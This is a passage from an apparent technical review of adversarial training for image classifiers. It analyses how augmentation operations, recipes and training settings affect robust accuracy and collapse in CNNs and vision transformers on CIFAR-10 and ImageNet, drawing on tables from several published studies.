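Rebuffi and colleagues cut RandAugment's list to one operation, set N to 1, and trained WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES. They did this for 15 operations, each at strengths M = 3 and M = 5. They usually trained two networks per setting and kept the one that did better on 1,024 validation images. They then compared each operation's robust accuracy on validation images with the median of all 15 at the same strength.

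They concluded that Invert, Posterize and Solarize significantly reduce robustness. The accuracies in the table come from adding the published differences to the medians.

| Operation | Robust accuracy at M = 3 | Difference from median | Robust accuracy at M = 5 | Difference from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 15 | 53.61% | 0 | 53.81% | 0 |
| Invert | 46.77% | −6.84 | 48.63% | −5.18 |
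| Posterize | 53.02% | −0.59 | 49.61% | −4.20 |
| Solarize | 51.46% | −2.15 | 54.30% | +0.49 |

The other 12 operations all came within 1.2 points of the median at both strengths. Only Invert did badly at both. Posterize looked harmless at M = 3, and Solarize was slightly better than the median at M = 5.

The Invert results also roughly indicate the noise. Invert has no strength setting, so its two scores are repeats of the same experiment, yet they differ by 1.9 points, not much less than the 2.8-point difference for Solarize. The direction of the strength scale could matter too. If the code raises Solarize's threshold as M grows, M = 5 is the milder setting.

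Rebuffi and colleagues then removed all three operations from the list and repeated their sweep over N = 1, 2 and 3 and M = 1, 3, 5 and 7. The best of the 12 combinations reached 56.51% robust accuracy with weight averaging, up from 55.46% with the full list, while clean accuracy fell from 86.65% to 86.30%. Combining the shorter list with CutMix gave 58.09% robust accuracy, compared with 57.50% for CutMix alone.

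The 1.05-point gain from the shorter list comes from removing three operations together and choosing N and M again, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. Removing the three operations also raises the chance of drawing each remaining one from 1 in 15 to 1 in 12.

Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that augmentation for robustness has to preserve low-level features, meaning local detail such as edges and textures. This can't require leaving pixel values unchanged, because Equalize, Contrast and Brightness alter values throughout the image and all three scored above the median at both strengths in their experiments.

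Invert, Posterize and Solarize are also a poor explanation for losses with AutoAugment, whose CIFAR-10 policy seldom applies them. Suppose the single-operation runs edited every image, and the harm is proportional to the share of images edited. Multiplying each operation's share under AutoAugment by its worse result gives an expected loss, in percentage points, of

$$0.008\times 6.84+0.012\times 4.20+0.076\times 2.15\approx 0.3$$

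AutoAugment did no harm in these experiments. With weight averaging it reached 55.68%, compared with 54.44% for padded crops, although the earlier version of the paper reported a lower result for AutoAugment than for padded crops. TRADES networks tend to lose robustness with AutoAugment, but there is therefore at least one exception.

### Colour, brightness and spatial operations

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* tested parts of AutoAugment on ResNet-18, using TRADES with a two-step training attack. The table gives robust accuracy under GAMA for each augmentation alone and as the second copy of each image in DAJAT, the method with separate batch-normalisation layers. Training with no augmentation gave only 43.20%, so the operations were probably added to flips and crops.

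| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in DAJAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 82.41% | 50.00% | 51.30% |
| AutoAugment | 82.54% | 48.11% | 51.23% |
| AutoAugment without spatial operations | 83.70% | 48.80% | 51.40% |
| Colour balance | 82.31% | 49.87% | 51.48% |
| Sharpness | 81.78% | 49.85% | 50.54% |
| Contrast | 82.45% | 46.54% | 50.77% |
| Brightness | 82.11% | 46.42% | 50.94% |

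AutoAugment lowered robustness by 1.89 points, and leaving out its spatial operations (shears, rotations and translations) recovered 0.69 of them. On their own, colour balance and sharpness hardly changed robustness, while brightness and contrast each lowered it by about 3.5 points, nearly twice as much as the whole policy. A single operation can lower robustness more than the whole policy does because AutoAugment applies each operation to only some of the images.

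The paper concludes that DAJAT removes the need to choose operations carefully, since even brightness and contrast beat flips and crops alone. DAJAT with flips and crops for both copies is a fairer comparison, because it also trains on two copies of each image. That control reached 51.30%, so brightness and contrast were still slightly harmful and colour balance gained only 0.18 points. But the paper elsewhere gives 49.88% for what appears to be the same control, and every operation in the table beats that.

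### Pairs of operations

Tack and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 with PGD-10, using either one augmentation or two in sequence. The augmentations were random crops with flips, rotations by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, Cutout, colour distortion and Gaussian blur. They arranged the results in a grid, with single augmentations on the diagonal and pairs in the other cells.

Adding Cutout or colour distortion to the crops improved PGD-10 accuracy, while rotation lowered it. Tack and colleagues suspect that Cutout and colour distortion help because they produce more varied images.

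The grid shows only the final network's robustness, so an operation can do well just by preventing the late decline. The training curves help a little to separate this effect from other gains in robustness. With Cutout added to crops and flips, robust accuracy was higher but still declined late in training, whereas with colour changes added it did not decline. Small differences in the grid are also hard to trust because it uses PGD-10, the attack that exaggerated AutoAugment's benefit.

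Tack and colleagues also removed the basic augmentations, crops and flips. Robust accuracy then rose only during the first 5% of training, while clean accuracy kept rising. The network lost accuracy under the same attack it trained on, so this was severe robust overfitting rather than catastrophic overfitting.

### Calibrating the strength

The strengths of different operations, such as a 12-degree rotation and a four-pixel shift, are hard to compare directly. Li and Spratling put operations on a common scale using their hardness measure, which compares a network's robust accuracy on original and edited test images. For each operation, they looked for strengths that lowered accuracy under PGD-50 from 46.93% to about 45%, 40% and so on down to 15%.

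| Level | Target robust accuracy | Hardness | Rotation | Sideways shift | Solarize threshold | Color strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.04 | 3° | 1 pixel | 253 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.17 | 7° | 3 pixels | 240 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 35% | 1.34 | 12° | 4 pixels | 224 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 30% | 1.56 | 15° | 6 pixels | 210 | – |
| 5 | 25% | 1.88 | 19° | 7 pixels | 195 | – |
| 6 | 20% | 2.35 | 23° | 9 pixels | 185 | – |
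| 7 | 15% | 3.13 | 31° | 11 pixels | 172 | – |

A Color strength of 1 leaves the image unchanged, and 0 removes all colour. At 0.1 the image is nearly grey, which is probably why Color has only three levels. Sharpness also has three.

Li and Spratling then trained WideResNet-34-1 models with PGD-10, each using one of 12 operations at one level. Each image had a 50% chance of being edited, and the results are averages over five runs. To keep variety from affecting the comparison, they fixed everything else about each operation. For instance, Cutout always removed the same part of the image.

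As with whole recipes, harder transformations mostly reduced robust overfitting but somewhat lowered clean accuracy. A few mild transformations improved both clean and robust accuracy. Cropshift, which crops the image and moves what remains to another position, did so at levels 1 and 2.

### The jump at level 3

Color, TranslateX and TranslateY did not follow the pattern. When these transformations were applied at level 3, robust overfitting and final robust accuracy abruptly returned to the values seen in networks trained without augmentation.

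Li and Spratling trained separate networks at each level, so the jump is a difference between the networks' final scores, not a collapse during a training run. Robustness without augmentation is also far from zero. Rebuffi and colleagues measured 42.27% for a WideResNet-28-10 trained without augmentation or weight averaging.

For Color, Li and Spratling suggest that turning images grey reduces the variety of the training data. Tack and colleagues found that colour distortion including greyscale helped, but they combined the greyscale with random colour changes, so their images stayed varied.

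The suggested explanation for the translation results is black borders. Most CIFAR-10 objects are near the centre, so a shift mainly removes background and leaves a black strip at one edge. The strip makes the images harder to learn because natural photographs rarely have one, but a longer shift only makes it wider. This could explain why robustness did not change steadily with distance, but not why a four-pixel shift should help less than a shift of three or six.

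The network's design might explain the result for the four-pixel shift. A standard WideResNet for CIFAR-10 halves the width and height of its internal image twice, so a four-pixel shift moves the final feature map by exactly one position. The network then averages over all positions, which largely cancels the move. Four is the only multiple of four among the shifts that Li and Spratling used, so training with an eight-pixel shift would be a simple test of this explanation. However, the network used for calibration was less robust on images shifted by four pixels than on images shifted by three, which counts against the explanation because the shift still affected the network.

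Li and Spratling treat the exceptions as a defect in their hardness measure. An edit can make test images easier to attack without making training images harder to learn.

### Why the rankings differ

The clearest conflict is over brightness and contrast. The table shows changes in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Study | Compared with | Brightness | Contrast | Color | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
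| Rebuffi and colleagues, M = 3 | Median of 15 operations | +0.98 | +1.17 | +0.39 | −0.39 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, M = 5 | Median of 15 operations | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.68 | +0.10 |
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* | Flips and crops | −3.58 | −3.46 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

The different reference points cannot explain this discrepancy, because it remains when Brightness is compared directly with Color within each study. Brightness is 0.6 points better or 0.1 points worse than Color in the results of Rebuffi and colleagues, but 3.5 points worse in the other study. The training objective and weight averaging are also unlikely causes, since both groups used TRADES and normally averaged the weights.

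The choice of test attack probably matters little, since scores under GAMA and AutoAttack differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points in the ResNet-18 study. The training attacks differed more, with ten steps in one study and two in the other, and the networks differed in size. Li and Spratling found that smaller networks cope less well with hard augmentation, which would fit the larger losses on ResNet-18.

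The strength of the transformation could have an even larger effect. In Li and Spratling's calibration, reducing brightness to 92% of its original value lowered robust accuracy on test images to about 45%, and reducing brightness to 56% lowered it to about 15%. Their IDBH recipe kept brightness and contrast at or above 50% to avoid extreme distortion. Two trials of "Brightness" could easily apply very different edits. Settling the conflict would require training both networks at the same brightness levels.

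The results for rotation are easier to reconcile because the studies used different angles. Tack and colleagues rotated images by at least 90 degrees and found that this did harm, whereas Li and Spratling rotated them by at most 31 degrees and found the usual reduction in robust overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues found rotation close to the median.

The effect of Solarize is less clear. Li and Spratling used thresholds from 253 down to 172, so only bright pixels changed. Solarize followed their general pattern of reduced overfitting, so a mild version is not necessarily harmful. They still left it out of IDBH, along with Invert and Posterize.

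*AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) restores Solarize and Posterize to the set of available edits. It trains a second network to choose the edits for each training image, and reports that this network's choices agree with earlier findings, including those of Rebuffi and colleagues. This is weaker evidence than an ablation because the second network learns to choose edits that make images vulnerable to attack without making them too unusual, which is only a proxy for robust accuracy. A rule meant to keep the edits varied also forces the network to use every edit occasionally, including harmful ones.

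### Interactions between operations

An experiment with a single operation can show that the operation, at a given strength, changes a given network's robustness, but it may be a poor guide to the operation's effect within a recipe. Li and Spratling tested this by choosing one operation at random for each image from a pool of equally hard ones. As the pool grew from zero to ten operations, clean and final robust accuracy both improved, especially with harder operations. An operation that does little by itself can therefore help by adding variety.

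Variety within an operation also matters. The final network was much more robust when Cutout was applied at random positions than when Cutout of the same size was applied at one fixed position.

When Li and colleagues removed the rule that keeps AROID's edits varied, the second network settled on a few edits. PreActResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack was lower without the rule, at 22.47 ± 18.9% compared with 50.57 ± 0.13%, and its clean accuracy was 73.88% compared with 84.68%. The wide spread in accuracy under AutoAttack suggests that some runs ended up far less robust than others. These are final scores, so it is unclear from them whether robustness collapsed during training or never developed.

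An even larger interaction appears in the DAJAT experiments, which trained ResNet-18 networks on four copies of each image, one augmented with flips and crops and three with AutoAugment. The experiments removed the separate batch-normalisation layers, the penalty for disagreement between copies, or both.

| Batch normalisation | Penalty for disagreement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
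| Separate | Yes | 86.67% | 51.81% |
| Separate | No | 85.31% | 51.67% |
| Shared | Yes | 86.68% | 43.57% |
| Shared | No | 75.64% | 4.20% |

Removing the penalty alone caused a drop of 0.14 points, and sharing the layers alone caused a drop of 8.24. Making both changes caused a drop of 47.6 points, compared with about 8.4 if the effects had added up.

The 4.20% score is by far the lowest that any of these studies reports with AutoAugment. The paper attributes it to difficulty in converging, which would mean that training failed, but the final score does not rule out a collapse. In either case, AutoAugment cannot be the whole cause, because ResNet-18 with shared layers and no penalty stayed robust when it trained on only one kind of image, whether augmented with AutoAugment or with flips and crops. The near-total loss appeared only when the same layers had to handle both kinds.

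Network size or the number of copies also seems to matter. On WideResNet-34-10, apparently with two AutoAugment copies and the penalty, sharing the layers lowered robust accuracy by only 3.4 points, from 57.22% to 53.86%.

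## Collapse under heavy augmentation in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16×16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then combine information from all the patches at once, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet starts by combining neighbouring pixels.

Transformers overfit easily on ImageNet, so researchers usually train them with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix together. The clearest published link between augmentation and a near-total lack of robustness comes from adversarial training that used this combination, not AutoAugment.

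### The failed DeiT-S run

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared the transformer DeiT-S (about 22 million weights) with ResNet-50 (about 25 million). They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, using a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255.

Each network used the usual training recipe for its type. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and none of the three heavy augmentations. DeiT-S used all three, along with AdamW, an optimiser that scales the update separately for each weight. ResNet-50 reached 38.70% accuracy under PGD-5, but DeiT-S only about 4%.

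Bai and colleagues then raised the strength of the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example from 1 to 9 for RandAugment. With this augmentation warm-up, DeiT-S reached 66.50% clean accuracy, about 44% under PGD-5 and 35.50% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack could only have lowered the failed network's 4%, so the real difference in robustness was probably more than 30 points.

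This is good evidence that augmentation mattered in this setup, because the warm-up changed only the strength of augmentation in the first tenth of training. But Bai and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so it is unclear how often the original recipe would fail with other random seeds.

### Catastrophic overfitting or failed training

Bai and colleagues write that training collapsed, but they give no clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy or training curve for the failed run. Without these, readers can't tell catastrophic overfitting from failed training.

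Clean accuracy would have been very different in the two cases. In the successful run, accuracy under PGD-5 was 66% of clean accuracy (43.95/66.50). If the failed network had the same ratio, its clean accuracy was only about 6%, so it had learned very little, though more than the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. After catastrophic overfitting, clean accuracy might have been 60% or more, and FGSM accuracy would also have been high.

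Researchers in this field also use "collapse" for networks that never learned, so the word alone doesn't show that a network learned and then failed. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, use it for a ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, that they trained with heavy augmentation. Its clean and robust accuracy were both 0.08%, slightly below chance. They normally tested the weights from the epoch with the highest FGSM accuracy. If they did so here, the network was no better than chance even at its best epoch, so it clearly never learned.

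### Too hard, or too hard too early

Bai and colleagues attribute the collapse to over-regularisation, meaning that heavy augmentation and the attack together made the training images too hard for DeiT-S to learn. This explanation implies that training failed, whereas in catastrophic overfitting the network learns to classify the attacked images easily. High clean accuracy in the failed run would therefore have been strong evidence against over-regularisation.

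This explanation needs a qualification, because the paper's own remedy shows that the images were not too hard for DeiT-S in general, though they may have been too hard for a network that had just started from random weights. After epoch 10, DeiT-S trained for another 90 epochs on images with full-strength augmentation and the full attack. It learned them well, even though the learning rate was still close to its peak when the augmentation reached full strength.

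Bai and colleagues also stabilised DeiT-S by training it with the ResNet recipe, which used SGD, a stepped learning-rate schedule and no strong augmentation. The model reached 59.9% clean accuracy and 31.9% PGD-100 accuracy, 6.6 and 8.4 points lower than with augmentation warm-up. Because the recipe changed the optimiser, the schedule and the augmentation together, the result does not show which of them caused the failure.

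### The ResNet-50 runs

Bai and colleagues also had trouble training ResNet-50 with the transformer recipe. Adversarial training collapsed when they switched the optimiser to AdamW, and it became very unstable, sometimes collapsing completely, when they tried RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. They give no scores for these runs either.

The same changes did little harm in ordinary training, so a recipe that works there can still fail when the attack is added to training. With a cosine learning-rate schedule, ResNet-50 had 77.4% clean accuracy using SGD and 76.4% using AdamW. Adding all three augmentations to the SGD recipe also gave 76.4%.

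The AdamW result also shows that heavy augmentation is not the only part of a transformer recipe that can make adversarial training fail. The word "sometimes" means that the outcome with heavy augmentation varied between runs.

ResNet-50 did benefit from one part of the transformer recipe, the GELU activation function. Replacing ReLU with this smoother alternative raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.41% to 35.51%, within 0.01 points of DeiT-S.

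### The same network without a collapse

Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the standard transformer recipe and saw no collapse. They used one-step training at 4/255 with full-strength augmentation from the start, and also added Random Erasing, which covers a random part of the image. The network reached 66.30% clean accuracy and 32.70% under AutoAttack.

This result is more convincing because they chose the epoch with the highest FGSM accuracy. Catastrophic overfitting raises FGSM accuracy, so this choice would tend to select a collapsed network if there was one, but the selected network was clearly robust.

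They suspect the learning rate explains the difference from the earlier failure. In their run, the rate rose to its peak over ten epochs, compared with five for Bai and colleagues. This fits the idea that the failure begins early, but they did not repeat their run with a five-epoch warm-up to check.

Another network provides evidence that the learning rate is not a complete explanation. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a transformer recipe with heavy augmentation and a five-epoch learning-rate warm-up in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for robust vision models. A network from this toolkit with the same design as DeiT-S reached about 39% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, its training attack apparently had three steps, and the extra steps could have prevented the original failure if it was catastrophic overfitting. A stronger attack should have made the failure worse if the images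 were simply too hard.

### Light augmentation and budget warm-up

Heavy augmentation can greatly reduce robustness even when training succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues changed the training recipe for XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million weights, one part at a time on ImageNet.

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
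| With budget warm-up over 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| With light augmentation as well | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| With ten times the weight decay as well | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Light augmentation (random crops, flips and small colour changes) accounted for 9.42 of the 13.08 points gained. Budget warm-up raises the perturbation budget steadily from zero, so halfway through a ten-epoch warm-up the attack may change each colour value by up to 2 levels instead of 4. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, rose from 0.05 to 0.5.

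They had chosen these settings using a much smaller network, XCiT-N12, with 3 million weights, on 100 ImageNet classes. Budget warm-up helped more in this smaller setup. Without it, the network trained poorly in the first few epochs and finished with 30.48% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD. A 20-epoch warm-up raised this to 34.88%.

They also tried all 16 combinations of RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing. These are some of the results:

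| Heavy augmentation | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.78% | 39.22% |
| Random Erasing | 67.28% | 39.22% |
| Mixup | 61.04% | 38.56% |
| RandAugment | 65.34% | 37.64% |
| CutMix | 61.62% | 36.30% |
| RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix | 57.60% | 36.06% |
| RandAugment and CutMix | 56.64% | 32.92% |
| RandAugment, CutMix and Random Erasing | 55.64% | 32.40% |

None of the 16 networks lost nearly all its robustness, and only 6.8 points separated the best from the worst. The combination that had failed for DeiT-S lowered XCiT-N12's robust accuracy by about three points. The effects are also not additive, since adding Mixup to RandAugment and CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.1 points.

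Training can collapse even with light augmentation. PoolFormer-M12, a related design that uses pooling instead of attention, collapsed with a weight decay of 0.5. With a weight decay of 0.05, it trained normally and reached 34.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.08% under heavy augmentation. Budget warm-up did not fix the failed ConvNeXt-T, which reached 44.44% only when Debenedetti and colleagues used their whole light recipe.

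### How augmentation affects the training attack

To measure how well short attacks worked during training, Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss under a k-step attack with the loss under PGD-200:

$$d_k=\frac{L(\theta,x+\delta_k,y)-L(\theta,x+\delta_{200},y)}{L(\theta,x+\delta_{200},y)}$$

If PGD-200 raises the loss to 4.0 and a one-step attack raises it to 3.0, d₁ is −0.25. A value near zero means the short attack is almost as strong as the long one.

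Short attacks were much less effective against XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation than against the same model trained with the light recipe. Augmentation could therefore plausibly cause catastrophic overfitting by weakening the attack used in training. This is unproven, because the two recipes also differed in weight decay. The heavily augmented network also kept more than 28% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its training attack had not become useless.

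The same experiments also produced a warning sign that looks more like catastrophic overfitting, this time without heavy augmentation. When Debenedetti and colleagues doubled the budget to 8/255, one-step training of XCiT-S12 with their light recipe led to strong label leaking, where the network picks up the correct label from the perturbation. Training with two attack steps solved the problem and gave 25.00% accuracy under AutoAttack.

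Heavy augmentation caused a different problem at an attack budget of 8/255, where the standard recipe failed until budget warm-up was added. Warm-up weakened only the early attack and left the augmentation at full strength, so a gentler start again seems to have been enough.

### Pre-training as a stabiliser

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used heavy augmentation at full strength from the first epoch of adversarial training. They avoided a collapse by starting from networks already trained to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their training attack used two steps and a budget of 4/255.

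Pre-training, heavy augmentation and longer training were added in turn. ViT-S has the same architecture as DeiT-S and started from a DeiT-S network's weights.

| Training | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, AutoAttack | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, crops only, 50 epochs | 61.5% | 31.8% | 64.0% | 37.1% |
| With pre-training | 66.8% | 39.1% | 69.4% | 41.6% |
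| With heavy augmentation as well | 65.2% | 39.2% | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| With 300 epochs instead of 50 | 69.2% | 44.0% | 72.4% | 48.6% |

With pre-trained starting weights, heavy augmentation barely changed the robustness of ViT-S and raised that of ConvNeXt-T by 4.9 points. But when Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights, training failed. The same augmentation can therefore improve robustness or make training fail, depending on the starting weights.

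The two attack steps are unlikely to be the main reason for this success. Singh and colleagues repeated the 50-epoch run with a single step, using a ConvNeXt-T whose first layer they replaced with a small stack of convolutions. The model reached 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.5% with two steps. They did not run the same check on ViT-S, which would have been the closest comparison to the failed DeiT-S run.

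Besides providing a good starting point, pre-training on heavily augmented images had taught the networks used here to handle the augmentation before the attack began. Bai and colleagues' warm-up used the opposite order, with the attack present from the start and the augmentation introduced gradually. Both orders worked, which suggests that the risk comes from exposing an untrained network to the attack and heavy augmentation at the same time.

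The table compares the runs on this network design, all on ImageNet at 4/255. The learning-rate warm-up figure for the runs by Bai and colleagues comes from Debenedetti and colleagues. Singh and colleagues list 90 epochs for the EasyRobust network, while Mao and colleagues describe a standard length of 300.

| Source | Starting weights | Attack steps | Heavy augmentation | Learning-rate warm-up | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
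|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Random | 1 | From the start | 5 epochs | 100 | About 4% (PGD-5) |
| Bai and colleagues | Random | 1 | Raised over 10 epochs | 5 epochs | 100 | 35.50% (AutoAttack) |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Random | 1 | From the start | 10 epochs | 110 | 32.70% (AutoAttack) |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Random | 1 | None | 10 epochs | 110 | 37.90% (AutoAttack) |
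| Mao and colleagues | Not stated | 3 | From the start | 5 epochs | 90 or 300 | 39.24% (AutoAttack) |
| Singh and colleagues | Pre-trained | 2 | From the start | 10 epochs | 50 | 39.2% (AutoAttack) |

Only one of the five runs with heavy augmentation failed. The other four each differed from it in at least one setting that could have made the early epochs easier or the attack more reliable.

Findings on weight decay also conflict. With pre-trained weights and heavy augmentation, raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered robust accuracy from 44.0% to 37.2% for a ViT-S with a convolutional first layer, and from 47.5% to 27.5% for the matching ConvNeXt-T. Debenedetti and colleagues had found 0.5 best with random starting weights and light augmentation. Augmentation and weight decay both regularize a network, so a weight decay that suits one training recipe may be too strong in another.

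### Mixup and CutMix against RandAugment

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, tested the augmentations separately on smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They adversarially trained pre-trained transformers, including ViT-B and Swin-B, for 40 epochs using SGD and PGD-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, CutMix and Mixup each made ViT-B more robust, as did combining them, while RandAugment made it less robust. Results for Swin-B on Imagenette were similar.

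Mo and colleagues plot these comparisons without reporting the numbers, but they used CutMix and Mixup together in their later experiments. Comparing those results with their earlier runs gives a rough estimate of the benefit under AutoAttack.

| Network and dataset | Crops and flips | With CutMix and Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 48.33% | 49.06% |
| DeiT-S, CIFAR-10 | 47.26% | 47.40% |
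| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 45.28% | 46.89% |
| ViT-B, Imagenette | 64.20% | 67.00% |
| DeiT-S, Imagenette | 60.20% | 63.40% |
| Swin-B, Imagenette | 74.00% | 74.60% |

The gains are small, and the Imagenette figures are imprecise. Every Imagenette score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests a test set of 500 images. DeiT-S's gain of 3.2 points would then amount to 16 images.

Mo and colleagues think that RandAugment makes the images too difficult. But in Debenedetti and colleagues' experiments, CutMix did more harm, with a loss of 2.9 points on its own compared with 1.6 for RandAugment. Those experiments used a far smaller network that started from random weights, and either difference could have changed which augmentation did more harm. It is too early to state a general rule about which augmentations suit transformers.

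### Failures without heavy augmentation

Mo and colleagues also made training fail completely with only crops and flips as augmentation. When they removed gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient at each weight update, ViT-B and DeiT-S finished with exactly 10% accuracy, chance level for ten classes, both on clean images and under AutoAttack on both datasets. Their gradients had exploded at the very beginning of training. Swin-B was barely affected, with 44.90% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without clipping and 45.28% with it.

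Exploding gradients could also explain the failed DeiT-S run on ImageNet. Mo and colleagues note that DeiT's usual training code does not clip gradients, and Bai and colleagues followed DeiT's recipe without mentioning clipping. Milder augmentation in the first epochs might have kept the gradients from exploding. Nobody has published the gradient sizes from that run, so this explanation is a guess.

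Some combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule can cause the same kind of failure. Swin-B dropped to 10% on both datasets with AdamW and a schedule that starts at the full learning rate. With AdamW and a cyclic schedule, it reached 45.20% on CIFAR-10. With SGD, it worked under either schedule.

Perturbation Random Masking, a training method, provides further evidence that the early epochs matter. It removes the attack's changes from randomly chosen patches, and the share of patches chosen falls steadily from 100% to zero over the first 5 to 20 epochs. CutMix and Mixup stay in use throughout. For ConViT-S, another transformer, the method raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.03% to 84.05% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.60% to 48.72%. ViT-B, which already trained well, gained only about one point.

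### Recent practice

Newer studies tend to avoid the conditions under which DeiT-S failed. *S2O* (2026) trains DeiT-S and ViT-B from pre-trained weights with SGD and gradient clipping, using only crops and flips as augmentation. *Ignition Phase* (2025) also starts its transformer from pre-trained weights and uses no complex augmentation. Pre-training has its own difficulties, and *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) proposes changing the perturbation budget on a schedule to improve the results.

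These choices make a collapse less likely, but they don't show whether the network in the failed DeiT-S run lost its robustness or never had any. Answering that would require rerunning the failed recipe and recording clean, FGSM and PGD accuracy from the first epoch, and no such rerun appears to have been published.

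## Recipes, code and random seeds: what it takes to blame one ingredient

Published training recipes usually differ in several settings at once, which makes the DeiT-S results and the AutoAugment trials on CIFAR-10 hard to interpret. A fair test of AutoAugment has to hold the other settings fixed and repeat each run enough times to tell an effect from chance.

### Settings that differ between codebases

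Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Training lasted 30 to 300 epochs, batches held 32 to 256 images, and weight decay took three values. They then trained networks with PGD-10 at 8/255, varying these and other settings, mostly one at a time. These are some of their results, measured at the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy.

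| Network | Setting | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | Default (weight decay 0.0005) | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Weight decay 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Weight decay 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Batch normalisation in evaluation mode during the attack | 87.38% | 56.04% | 51.93% |
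| ResNet-18 | Default | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| ResNet-18 | AdamW instead of SGD | 81.68% | 46.58% | 42.39% |
| ResNet-18 | Label smoothing of 0.3 | 82.51% | 54.34% | 49.24% |
| ResNet-18 | Budget warm-up over 10 epochs | 82.64% | 53.65% | 48.44% |

Reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points but clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. The 5.8-point drop is more than twice the largest drop in any of the AutoAugment trials. Someone who compared an AutoAugment network from one laboratory with a baseline from another could therefore mistake a difference in weight decay for an effect of augmentation.

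The batch-normalisation setting is easy to overlook because it concerns only the code that generates the attack. In training mode, a ten-step attack mixes statistics from ten sets of partly altered images into the stored running averages, which evaluation mode leaves unchanged. Across six network designs, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by about 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points.

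The original TRADES code and the code by Rice and colleagues differ in weight decay, the random start of the attack and batch-normalisation mode. Pang and colleagues found that these choices together can change robust accuracy by about five points.

These results are a reason to be careful with comparisons that depend on differences of a few percentage points. They aren't evidence about sudden collapse, because all of these networks stayed robust. The same is true of their runs with random-start FGSM, which lasted only 15 epochs and reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 42.99% with a weight decay of 0.0002 and 44.06% with 0.0005.

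### Small choices that decide whether a run collapses

One-step training can be far more sensitive. In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained PreActResNet-18 with plain FGSM at 8/255 for 110 epochs, using flips and crops. With the standard network, robust accuracy soon fell to zero.

They then raised the stride of the first convolution, the distance the filter moves between positions, from one pixel to two. This prevented the collapse, and the network finished with 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. They reduced the stride of a later layer to keep the final feature map the same size. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function also prevented the collapse, giving 43.0%. If a collapse occurs in one codebase but not another, the cause may therefore be a network detail that neither paper's abstract mentions.

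Their experiment with masked pixels is more directly relevant to augmentation. The code set a random share of each image's pixels to zero before computing the FGSM perturbation.

| Share of pixels masked | PGD-50 accuracy, new mask each time | PGD-50 accuracy, same mask throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 47.9% | 47.2% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 47.2% |

An image edit can evidently prevent a collapse, and a modest change in the edit's strength can determine whether it does. With random masks over 10% or 20% of the pixels, the collapse still happened, but near the end of training. Cutout also blanks pixels, so the full AutoAugment recipe might make one-step training safer rather than less safe.

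### Learning-rate schedules

The same paper conflicts with an earlier one on whether networks trained with random-start FGSM stay robust through a long run. Li, Liu and colleagues report 45.4% PGD-50 accuracy at the end of 110 epochs. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* describes 25 runs of 100 epochs in which every network had collapsed by epoch 70. Both groups trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an initial learning rate of 0.1.

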